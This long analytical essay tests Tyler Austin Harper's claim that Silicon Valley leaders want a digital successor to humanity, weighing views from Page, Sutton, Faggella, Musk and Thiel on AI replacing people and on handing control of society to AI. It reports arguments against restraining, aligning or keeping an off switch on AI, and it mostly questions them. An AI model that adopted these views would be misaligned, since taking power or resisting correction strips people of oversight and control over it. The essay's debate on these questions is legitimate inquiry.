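# Tyler Austin Harper on technologists who welcome human replacement by AI

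## Who is Tyler Austin Harper, and what does he object to?

Tyler Austin Harper is a staff writer at The Atlantic and a former professor who studied the history of fears about human extinction. In his 2026 Atlantic essay *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, he wrote that many of Silicon Valley's leaders are trying to create a digital successor to humanity. He objects to that project and thinks people need a positive account of what a human being is to resist it.

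Harper attacks a view usually called AI successionism, which holds that artificial intelligence should replace humanity, or may acceptably do so, even if humans die out. His essay uses the phrase "digital successor species" instead. The philosopher Émile Torres, who writes on the ethics of human extinction, made the charge before him, arguing in Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a future in which digital "post-humans" replace people.

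### Career and writings on AI

Harper earned his doctorate in comparative literature at New York University, then taught literature, film and the history of science at Bates College in Maine as an assistant professor of environmental studies. He studies how people imagined human extinction before the atomic bomb, and Princeton University Press has signed his book on the subject, *The Paranoid Animal*. According to a speaker's biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Harper argues in the book that Romantic-era writers, influenced by geological theories about sudden catastrophes in the Earth's past, saw extinction as fate. After Darwin, he argues, British authors and scientists came to see it as a risk that technology might reduce. Harper places this change between 1800 and 1945 and treats it as a forerunner of present debates about AI, nuclear war and climate change.

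He has written for The Atlantic since 2023, according to Briefly's *The Atlantic Hires Jenna Johnson and Dan Zak as Senior Editors*, at first as a contributing writer. He also co-hosts *Time to Say Goodbye*, a podcast mostly about politics and culture. His main writings on AI are three essays:

- January 26, 2024, The New York Times: Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, compares today's fears about AI, climate and war with a similar wave of pessimism in the 1920s.
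- June 6, 2025, The Atlantic: *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, neither think nor feel, and that the public needs to know it.
- June 2, 2026, The Atlantic: *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* calls the industry's dehumanizing ambitions a sin and asks what idea of the human could stand against them.

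Succession takes up a small part of this output, and a smaller part of everything he has published. When The Atlantic hired him, its editor praised his range. MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Hires Three Staff Writers* reprinted the examples of extreme fishing off Montauk, gun ownership and ChatGPT on college campuses. His articles from June to November 2025 in the RealClearBooks archive concern *The Simpsons*, competitive bird-watching, a mail carrier's memoir and the novelist Peter Benchley. Of about forty episodes of the podcast Time To Say Goodbye between late August 2025 and mid-May 2026, four have AI in their titles or descriptions. One of those discussed Harper's theory about whether AI was the antichrist, in a conversation about organized religion. None of the four descriptions mentions a successor to humanity.

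Harper's 2025 essay does not fit easily with his later one. In it he called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by guessing which word is likely to come next. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* excerpted a passage in which he complained that Mark Zuckerberg had gone from promising that Facebook would make friendship flourish to offering AI friends in place of lost human ones. He found hope in a Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better.

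The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) criticized his account of the technology. Its author installed GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text, and typed in a question about who was president in 1880. The model continued the sentence with invented history. Today's chatbots behave differently because developers also train them to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. While she was writing the column, Anthropic's Claude was modifying a video game for her, and it found and fixed a crash from a screenshot of the error message. A reader objected beneath the column that the later training only shifts the predictions and that the models still produce text one piece at a time. That is a fair description of how the models work, but it is very little evidence of what they can do, and the column has the stronger argument on that question.

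In 2025, Harper described language models as mere probability gadgets. If they were, a digital successor species would be a salesman's fantasy. He does not repeat that description in his 2026 essay. He grants that the machines' imitation may become very impressive, and he still objects to the ambition to create a successor. A reader can therefore reject what he wrote about the machines in 2025 and still take seriously what he wrote about their makers in 2026.

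### The successor claim in its setting

Most of the 2026 essay is about the word "sin". Harper writes that the word embarrasses him, but he keeps returning to it because nothing else seems strong enough. His opening examples include companies that market digital girlfriends to the young and heartsick, and robot companions to the old and lonely. Another is a billionaire, whom he does not name, who plans to sell intelligence as a utility like water or electricity, after training it on what Harper calls humanity's stolen intellectual property.

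He then observes that the critics who best express his unease are Christians, including the Catholic philosopher Charles Taylor, the Presbyterian theologian Carl Trueman and Pope Leo XIV. Eight days earlier, on May 25, 2026, Leo had attended the presentation of his encyclical (a formal letter of church teaching) on AI (KQED, *Why Pope Leo Wants to 'Disarm' A.I.*, 2026). Secular critics, in Harper's telling, mostly stick to measurable harms, such as pollution, biased algorithms, surveillance and lost jobs. He calls these arguably the most pressing AI issues. But even if governments and companies solved all of them, the technology would still unsettle old ideas of human dignity and threaten to take over the most interesting parts of life and work.

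Harper brings up succession only at this point in his Atlantic article. He quotes the social critic Ivan Illich, who warned in 1971 that people who build a wholly artificial environment must keep remaking themselves to fit it, and who concluded that "man himself is at stake". Harper says AI raises the stakes because many of Silicon Valley's leaders "attempt to bring about a digital successor species". He attributes this to their belief that "humanity's evolutionary destiny is to usher in a higher form of intelligence". In the next sentence, he turns to the defence of humanity and the positive account of human nature that he thinks it requires.

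In half a sentence, Harper makes three claims that need different evidence. He says that "many" leaders are involved, that they are attempting this and not merely musing about it, and that they are motivated by a belief about evolutionary destiny. The claim about motive is the hardest to establish, because an executive who builds very powerful AI for profit, or for fear that a rival will do it first, might bring about a successor species without holding any such belief. Harper neither names nor quotes any leader in the passage, so a reader cannot test the accusation from the essay alone.

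He also doesn't say that the humans would die. A successor can take over while its predecessor is still alive, and "usher in" doesn't rule out people living on in some lesser role. This passage seems to share the theme of substitution with the digital girlfriends at the start of the essay, since a chatbot companion takes the place of one person in someone's life and a successor species would take the place of everyone.

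### Successionism, pro-extinctionism and transhumanism

Successionism is a moral position, and Vox journalist Sigal Samuel explains the reasoning behind it in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. Successionists believe that AIs could become morally better than people. They infer that it would be wrong to restrain such machines, or even to align them with human values, as most AI companies say they intend to do. They conclude that humanity should hand over the world, even if it goes extinct as a result. When Samuel discussed the movement on the Vox podcast The Gray Area, the programme's summary described successionists as seeing AI as humanity's "rightful successor", which implies that AI would be entitled to take over.

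Pro-extinctionism is older and broader. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, defines its main versions by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process by which the last people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. Pro-extinctionists add that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. These two judgements are compatible, and Torres reports that many pro-extinctionists rule out any route to extinction that would hurt people, shorten lives or override anyone's choices.

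Their reasons vary. Philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists want no more creatures like us, whereas the technologists Torres describes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* want something better to replace us. The most extreme are the efilists, who would end all sentient life to end suffering. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres puts their number at a few hundred and argues that the influential form of pro-extinctionism is tied to popular Silicon Valley ideologies.

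Successionism and pro-extinctionism overlap. Someone who thinks the world would be better if AIs replaced humans holds both views, but someone who thinks only that this would be acceptable is a successionist and not necessarily a pro-extinctionist.

Transhumanism is the project of using technology to change human beings radically, up to merging with machines. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* lists some of the hoped-for results: indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and the mathematical ability of a John von Neumann. Torres classes transhumanism among the theories on which extinction would be a terrible loss, since dead people cannot become posthuman. But this classification depends on what "humanity" means. If it includes our altered descendants, transhumanists want humanity to flourish for a very long time. If it covers only our present species, humanity has died out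 in a future populated entirely by posthumans, and Torres notes that some of these theories then count as pro-extinctionist. Critics and transhumanists can easily misunderstand each other because they may be using different, equally legitimate definitions.

### Predicting, accepting and wanting replacement

People who talk about AI replacing humanity may be predicting it, saying they could live with it, or hoping for it. To tell these apart, suppose humanity were offered a way to keep every future AI safely under control forever, without giving anything up. Someone who only predicts replacement might accept the offer with relief, someone who could live with replacement would see no great need to accept, and someone who wants replacement would refuse.

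Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent and dreads it. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, sounds more accepting. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella goes further, saying in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor".

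People who build AI do not necessarily want it to replace humanity. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and he went on to run one of them. Taken at face value, his remark was a prediction. Carrying on despite it may have been reckless, but it does not show that he wanted AI to replace us.

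Talk of inevitability also makes it harder to tell whether someone predicts replacement or welcomes it. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that this makes room for ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Calling replacement inevitable is a forecast, but it can also serve as consent, because people have no duty to prevent something they can't prevent. Harper's phrase "evolutionary destiny" is similarly ambiguous, since a destiny is both something that will happen and something one is meant to fulfil. His verb "attempt" is less ambiguous. People who attempt to bring about a successor species want one, at least in the sense of aiming at it, so quotations from technologists who only expect to be replaced would not support his claim.

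It also matters what replaces us. In Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres distinguishes two routes to a digital future. In the first, people upload their minds to computers and continue in a new form. In the second, engineers build autonomous AIs that are entirely separate from us, as ChatGPT is, and these inherit the world. Torres doubts that people would survive uploading. If a computer could hold you, it could hold two copies of you, and if one copy then died, you would be alive and dead at once. Torres concludes that a self cannot be duplicated, so uploading would not preserve you. If that is right, uploading everyone would also replace everyone, only more slowly. Some philosophers would reject this last inference because they think what matters in survival can continue without strict identity. For them, an upload might be nearly as good as going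 on living.

In a 2024 essay, Harper quotes H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1928 that nature had always offered species under pressure a choice between transformation and extinction, and that ours was in "an intense phase of transition". Harper remarked that both outcomes are transitions. In his 2026 essay on successors, he does not specify which he has in mind. The phrase "digital successor species", in a piece about chatbots, points to independent machines, but he soon quotes the pope's warning against the "supposed optimization of the species", which sounds more like a complaint about re-engineering people. His description could cover both an executive who hopes to merge with a computer and one who hopes that computers will outlive us, though only the second is plainly an AI successionist.

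## Which technology figures welcome replacement by AI, and are there many?

Harper's essay in The Atlantic names no technologist, so anyone checking his claim has to find the leaders first. Journalists and other critics often mention Larry Page, Richard Sutton, Daniel Faggella, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. These men's remarks are a fair test of his claim, though their views differ.

The idea goes back at least to 1987, when the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that machines would grow into something "transcending everything we know", and that people could be proud when the machines called themselves our descendants. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces the industry's later enthusiasm for leaving biology behind to visions like this one. Moravec also expected human minds to move into code, so his "descendants" could be people in a new form or machines that people had built.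 Technologists since then have often been just as unclear about which they mean.

### Larry Page and Richard Sutton

Page, a co-founder of Google, comes closest to the kind of leader Harper describes. At a birthday party for Musk in 2015, he argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, traces the story to *Life 3.0*, a book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. David A. Price also told it in a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". In his summary, Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win. Page also called Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side, meaning that Musk gave digital beings less weight because of their species. The excerpt on Slashdot dates the conversation to 2017,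 but that is the year Tegmark's book came out.

The word "desirable" goes beyond prediction, and "cosmic evolution" is close to Harper's "evolutionary destiny". But the evidence is other people's memories of an argument at a party, and Musk, who has repeated the story, later started AI companies that compete with Google. Neither Price nor Landymore describes Page as hoping that humans would die, though anyone who wants the best minds to win must accept that those minds may not be human.

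Sutton's views are easier to establish because he states them himself. He said in 2015 and again in 2023 that people should not resist succession. In 2025 he explained his position to Price, comparing AIs to children and asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. After his remark about human DNA, he said that most species eventually go extinct. If humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he added, "I think it would be OK".

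Sutton accepts replacement on a condition, but he did not tell Price that it is met. His comparison with children supports only part of his position, because parents can refuse an off switch for a child without agreeing to let the child kill them.

Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. Sutton influences the industry through his research. He helped found reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial, error and reward that AI companies now use widely. Whether he counts as one of "Silicon Valley's leaders" depends on how loosely Harper meant the phrase.

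### Daniel Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella wants AI to replace humanity and organizes events to promote the idea. His "worthy successor" would be so powerful and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life. AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended one of his symposia, held in a $30 million mansion, according to a journalist's report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted in part. Faggella told the journalist that the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

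Faggella's invitation suggests that he would not want every AI kept safely under human control forever. He was blunter with Price, telling him that opposable thumbs would not be the "eternal locus of all moral value", as Landymore reports.

He does not welcome every AI successor, though. His January interview with NonZero Newsletter (2026) covered two traits of a worthy successor and "succession scenarios to avoid". Presumably he too would consider it a disaster if an AI that lacked those traits killed everyone.

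Faggella's views are not in doubt, as Page's are, but he runs a research firm and a series of events rather than a company that builds leading AI models, which limits his value as evidence for Harper's claim. At one gathering he told a speaker that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with a human-centred view. Because an organizer has reason to exaggerate support for his cause, this remark is good evidence that the support was narrow.

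### Elon Musk's bootloader

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader for twelve years, but his tone has changed. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main operating system and then hands over to it. On August 3, 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, in a post that opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be one. On October 5, 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

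Several readers took the last post as an endorsement of replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of their reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally made his endgame clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Musk's AI company, said Musk had claimed that "we are building a successor species".

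Musk had certainly stopped presenting the bootloader idea as something he hoped was false. But he didn't say in the post what would happen to people afterwards, and the metaphor doesn't settle it. A computer normally keeps its bootloader and uses it again at the next start, though the bootloader doesn't control what the machine does in between. Taken literally, the comparison suggests that humanity is more likely to lose its importance than to die out.

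Musk's other statements are mixed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he continued to warn about AI's dangers. In September, weeks before the post, he had endorsed a call to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Wright describes him as a firm believer that humans will one day merge with machines, and SpaceX's stated mission is to protect humanity from extinction by settling other planets. Musk now seems to accept that AI will surpass people and to see some glory in having started it, but one sentence on social media isn't enough to show that he wants people gone.

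### Peter Thiel's pause

Thiel, an investor, is the weakest of the five cases. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated before answering "Yes", and critics have since cited the hesitation.

Just before this, Douthat had said that some people in AI hoped for "some kind of creation of a successor species" or for a merger of mind and machine, according to Tech Policy Press. Thiel's pause could mean that he was reluctant to defend humanity, or that he was working out what Douthat meant by humanity. Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their "whole body".

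In the Tech Policy Press article, Torres infers that transhumanists like Thiel apparently want a new species to take over and rule the world. Thiel himself didn't go that far. He described people changing, whereas successionists want AIs to replace them. Harper could reasonably object to such changes too, but he would be objecting to transhumanism and would need a different argument from the one he would use against Page or Faggella.

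Critics sometimes blur this difference by grouping technologists together. Wright's article has a headline claiming that the end of humanity "Has Always Been Part of the Plan", and it includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen alongside Thiel and Musk. Yet Wright says that Andreessen's 2023 manifesto presents humanity as the rightful master of the cosmos, an ambition that may seem reckless or absurd but keeps humans in charge.

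### How common is successionism?

Price looked for others who shared Sutton's opinion and concluded that it was "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. His best source was Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works as a researcher at Microsoft but does not speak for the company. Lanier had been hearing at AI conferences that having children makes people too committed to the human species. He told Price that AI researchers regularly voiced such sentiments at dinners and parties. But he called the number of believers "small", adding that they were "positioned in stations of great influence".

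A small group could supply much of the conversation, because people enjoy discussing shocking ideas they do not hold, and the same few enthusiasts can attend many dinners. Lanier's estimate is informal, but people may say things at dinner that they would not say to a reporter. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also treats the view as a minority one. Kulveit calls successionism "less common" than some other ways that people close to AI make peace with its dangers, such as believing that it is better if the good guys build the technology.

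Other observers think the number is much larger. A July 2026 article in The Nation claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from those who fear AI to those who want to speed it up, agrees that the future will be digital and that the age of biological humans is ending. *Why I am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently advanced AI with the right values. That view is compatible with working on AI safety, since a person can want a good successor and still fear a bad one.

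Some of the disagreement over numbers comes from counting different groups. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most believers in the dominant Silicon Valley worldview want posthumans to take over from our species, but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Many of these believers therefore reject AI successionism. Torres rightly treats this as a reason to worry about more people, but a critic cannot count them all among those who would be content to leave the world to AI systems descended from ChatGPT.

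The Nation's description is broader still, since it includes anyone who agrees that the future will be digital. Someone can predict that future and dread it. None of these writers counts the people who welcome replacement, and asking AI researchers directly would be far more informative than relying on impressions of them.

### Handing over control

In the autumn of 2026, much of the argument turned from replacement to "handover", the idea that people should give a superintelligent AI final control over society. Supporters hope people would be happy under this arrangement. Torres discusses *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity willingly gives all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs. This is still a kind of succession, since AIs would take humanity's place in charge of the world, but it does not require anyone to die or to consider human extinction acceptable.

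This milder idea seems to have many supporters. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns control rather than extinction, so it doesn't measure how many AI researchers want humanity replaced.

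Even people who expect AI to rule may not want it to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who sees no option for humanity other than AI rule once superintelligence exists. He tells her this is "not my preferred outcome" but is much better than everyone dying. Helping to build the thing he expects to rule over him may be a serious moral failing, but it doesn't show that he welcomes a successor. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote this, though she had already found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

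The dispute became public on November 25, 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) described a debate over whether people should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, thought humanity would hand over decisions to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

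Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills (2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*) wrote that Amodei also accused his rivals of taking "vibes-based" positions. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

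The people in charge of AI at four major companies all publicly supported human control. If they meant it, they do not want AI to replace humanity, and they are the people a reader would expect "Silicon Valley's leaders" to include. But they also had good reason to say it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans and reports that the public does not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. An executive who privately favoured handover would be foolish to announce it. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, and Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Even if Williams is right, Amodei would support AI rule but not necessarily human extinction.

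Wright says the most common defence of building such dangerous machines is fear of a rival, and he quotes Amodei's September 2026 warning that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". Wright thinks this argument assumes that superintelligence is inevitable. He may be right, but people can assume that without holding any belief about humanity's evolutionary destiny.

The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Harper's. A few influential technologists accept or want an AI successor, and some of them, especially Page, give the evolutionary reason that Harper describes. Many more people in the industry expect AI to surpass humanity, would let it govern, or hope to become more than human themselves. Harper's "many" is plausible if he counts all of these people as welcoming a "digital successor species". If he means that many of Silicon Valley's leaders are deliberately building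 independent machines to replace humanity because they believe this is our evolutionary destiny, their public statements do not support him.

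## Why does Harper think humanity should not give way to machines?

Harper believes that people share a nature worth protecting, however capable machines become. He says little about what that nature is. He spends most of his June 2026 essay in The Atlantic arguing that critics of AI need an account of human nature, and that Christians have a better one than many secular writers do.

### The argument of the 2026 essay

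His reasoning has four steps:

1. People cannot defend humanity against a digital rival unless they have a positive idea of what humanity is.
2. Many secular critics have only a negative idea. They define the human by what machines cannot yet do, so they have less to defend each time the machines improve.
3. Christians believe that God made human beings in his own image. This has nothing to do with ability, so a machine cannot undermine it by matching what people can do.
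4. Critics of AI should therefore start from some universal human nature or essence that technology must not encroach on. They need not become religious to do so.

Harper draws on three Christian writers, including Ivan Illich and Carl Trueman. A 1971 passage by Illich about people who remake themselves to fit an artificial environment leads Harper to worry that technology may change what people are, as well as what happens to them. In *The Desecration of Man*, Trueman calls "What is man?" the question of our time. He also doubts that the word "dehumanized" means anything if human nature is only "an empty cipher".

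Harper borrows Pope Leo's description of modern life, in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as a "paradox of material progress and anthropological regression". Leo means that people live less and less like human beings even as they have more and more. He calls progress "valuable in itself" and isn't hostile to technology, but he asks people to look hard at the idea of humanity that guides progress. Father Massaro, a Jesuit quoted in America's *Orwell, Asimov and predicting the future of A.I* (2026), thinks Leo wants to help people decide in good conscience how they will relate to new technologies at work, at school and in civic life.

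Trueman's point is good when the complaint is dehumanization, because a critic who says that a digital girlfriend dehumanizes a lonely young man needs some idea of what a properly human life would offer him. But people may not need a theory of humanity to object to replacement, since parents protect their children without first working out what a child is.

A positive account of human value also carries a risk. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that anyone who says what determines value has to allow that replacing humans might be "objectively optimal". For example, if humans matter because they love and create, then an AI that loved more deeply and created more would seem to matter more. Harper needs an account in which humans matter because they are human, so that nothing else could surpass them. This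 helps explain why the Christian account appeals to him.

### Remainder humanism and the 2025 essay

Harper calls the negative idea "remainder humanism", a term he takes from Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University and directs its Digital Theory Lab. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby described it as the habit of saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly". ChatGPT made this habit hard to maintain, because fluent conversation was one of the abilities people still claimed as their own. Weatherby says that the linguist Emily Bender then retreated to the view that the essence of language is what a speaker intends. He groups Noam Chomsky with her for holding that language is really about thought, not words. But Chomsky is a poor example of a retreat, since Weatherby himself notes that Chomsky has said this since 1957, before any chatbot existed.

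*Computation and its Connotations*, an essay that discusses Weatherby's book, describes the same habit across the humanities. Academics who oppose big tech have set aside their own tradition's criticisms of the idea of a self-sufficient human subject and now appeal to emotion, imagination or life itself as things machines might never have.

Weatherby's work supports Harper's complaint about secular critics but not his remedy. Weatherby thinks that language models produce real language and that language was never entirely human. He would study what the models have revealed about language instead of looking for the part that machines can't reach. The scholar Ted Underwood, praising Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025), called remainder humanism "a defensive insistence on a human essence" that shrinks as technology advances. Harper also wants critics to insist on a human essence, but one they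 can describe positively.

Harper had drawn a line of this kind himself a year before he made that complaint. In a passage from his June 2025 Atlantic essay, reprinted by Slashdot, he wrote that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He was answering executives such as Sam Altman, who had boasted that ChatGPT-4.5 made users feel they were "talking to a thoughtful person". He also cited *The AI Con*, by Bender, the linguist whom Weatherby accuses of remainder humanism, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They say that people who read fluent text automatically imagine a mind behind it and must learn to stop.

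Kelsey Piper, who compared GPT-2 with today's chatbots in a column in The Argument, first argues that later training has made the models more than text predictors. When she asked GPT-2 to answer a history question in iambic pentameter, it treated her words as part of a document and invented a story about a Mrs. Taylor. A current model given the same request wrote a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, though not a very good one. Current models can also produce deliberately unlikely text when asked. Piper takes this to show that prediction is an ability the model can use, even to choose unlikely words, and not a full description of the model.

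She also bases her case on the models' ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, balance competing constraints, detect their own mistakes and change their approach. Some readers who commented on the column were unimpressed. One had asked Claude to add a major feature to a software project and spent so long hunting for subtle bugs that using it saved no time. Another pointed out that Anthropic was still advertising more than 100 engineering jobs.

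Those were reasonable complaints about the tools of early 2026, but AI has since done work that hardly any human could do. An Anthropic employee, working with Claude, recently announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* cites the result as evidence that AI is "exceptional at mimicking human achievement". That is an odd description, because a text that only resembled a proof would not prove the hypothesis.

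The result doesn't show that Claude has experiences, or that it grasps prime numbers the way a mathematician does. Harper could still say that Claude lacks understanding in some deeper sense. But Piper had already warned against this move, which amounts to remainder humanism. She wrote that one can always insist that human intelligence is "whatever specific remaining thing humans can do and AIs ...".

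Harper does not mention his 2025 essay in the 2026 one, so it is hard to know whether he sees a conflict between them. But the earlier essay relies on the kind of line he calls inadequate in the later one. In 2025 he hoped that people who understood what language models "can and cannot do" would know which parts of life to keep from them. That advice gets weaker as models become able to do more.

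Harper made a better argument in the same Atlantic essay, where he objected to AI friends. He argued that the purpose of friendship is not to be personalized, and that friendship requires give-and-take with another human being. A chatbot could become far more capable and still not meet this requirement, because it would still not be a human being.

### Humans in the image of God

In the 2026 essay, Harper's alternative to remainder humanism is the doctrine of the *imago Dei*, Latin for "image of God". If people are special because they come from a transcendent source, he writes, then "what the robots can or cannot do is in some sense irrelevant". On this view, an infant or a person with advanced dementia bears God's image as fully as a great mathematician, and humanity loses nothing when a machine beats the mathematician. Christianity also gives people a purpose, which Harper summarizes as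 loving God and one another, spreading life on Earth and looking after its creatures.

But the doctrine may be false, even if it strengthens people's resolve, and atheists can't start believing in God just because the belief would be useful against Silicon Valley. Harper doesn't ask them to. He calls himself "a not especially observant Presbyterian" and says it would be hypocritical of him to demand that others become more religious, so he can't offer secular readers the doctrine's advantages. He tells them to find "a similarly deep line of reasoning" but does not supply one.

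Christians haven't always kept the image of God separate from human abilities, either. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas both located it chiefly in the mind, with its power to understand and love. Aquinas even concluded that, on the whole, angels bear the image more perfectly than people do because their nature is more purely intellectual, so his view doesn't guarantee that humans rank highest. Massaro, too, describes machines as "lacking sentience" and unable ever to substitute for human creativity, care and love. He may be right, but a Christian argument that relies on what machines can't do is as vulnerable as a secular one if machines later prove able to do it.

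Secular readers could try to find a universal human nature in biology. Human beings share an ancestry, a long childhood, a body that ages and a need for other people, and no machine will acquire that history by getting better at mathematics. This positive description is probably true, but it doesn't show that creatures of this kind ought to continue. Richard Sutton could accept all of it and still repeat that there is nothing sacred about human DNA.

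### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

Successionists often go further and call the preference for humans speciesism, as Larry Page did when he argued with Elon Musk. They compare it to racism, which gives some people's interests less weight because of their race, even though race has no bearing on how much someone can suffer or feel pleasure. Successionists think species is just as irrelevant. In their view, if an AI had richer experiences than any human, or greater moral worth, siding with humans merely because they are human would be the same sort of mistake.

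Nobody has shown that any AI has experiences, so for now the argument is hypothetical. But Harper can't rely much on this, because consciousness would be one more difference between humans and machines that might someday disappear. He needs a reason that would hold even if a machine became conscious.

Sigal Samuel offers a secular reason in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which, like Harper's essay, calls for a new defence of the human. She argues that value is always value to someone. If she is right, the universe has no interests of its own for humans to frustrate, which undermines Sutton's suggestion that we might be "holding the universe back".

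Samuel's point works well against successionists who claim to speak for the cosmos. It works less well against those who argue on behalf of the machines, because things would also have value to an AI that had experiences. People and AIs would then have competing interests, and her principle gives no way to decide whose should come first.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed that kind of conflict in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Christopher Grau (2016) explains and defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams agrees that there is no cosmic point of view, but says that people who favour humans don't need one and need only say that human beings "matter more to us". Grau complains that philosophers often misread Williams on this, as does Diamond (2018) in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*.

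Williams's opponents think that moral status depends on properties such as sentience, rationality or the capacity for moral agency. Williams asks why those properties count. If they count because people care about them, then people also care about being human, and that preference has the same basis. If the properties are "simply better", someone outside human life must be judging them, and Williams thinks no such judge exists.

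Williams then imagines that aliens arrive who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us. This is the successionists' case, with aliens in place of AIs. Williams suspects that his opponents might end up as collaborators, because they could not be sure their wish to resist was more than "another self-serving prejudice". Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people may resist absorption by a stronger neighbour. He thinks we already have this loyalty and act on it, as when we hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building and send help without asking for more details.

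Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist at Oxford, replied that a racist could say the same. Williams had noted that racists usually defend themselves with false claims, such as claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans seldom offer further justification. Savulescu thinks this difference is accidental, because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no support. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, and that Williams openly allowed that the difference might not clear humanism of the charge. Savulescu also says that his side can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. According to the abstract of *A Sensible Speciesism?*, he also objects that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

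A set of lecture notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, argues that loyalty to a group is sometimes admirable and sometimes vicious, so it seems to need a justification, yet Williams thinks that loyalty to humanity needs none. The notes add that, in his example of the fire, we would not send the same help if the person inside were in a permanent vegetative state, which suggests that we care about more than species.

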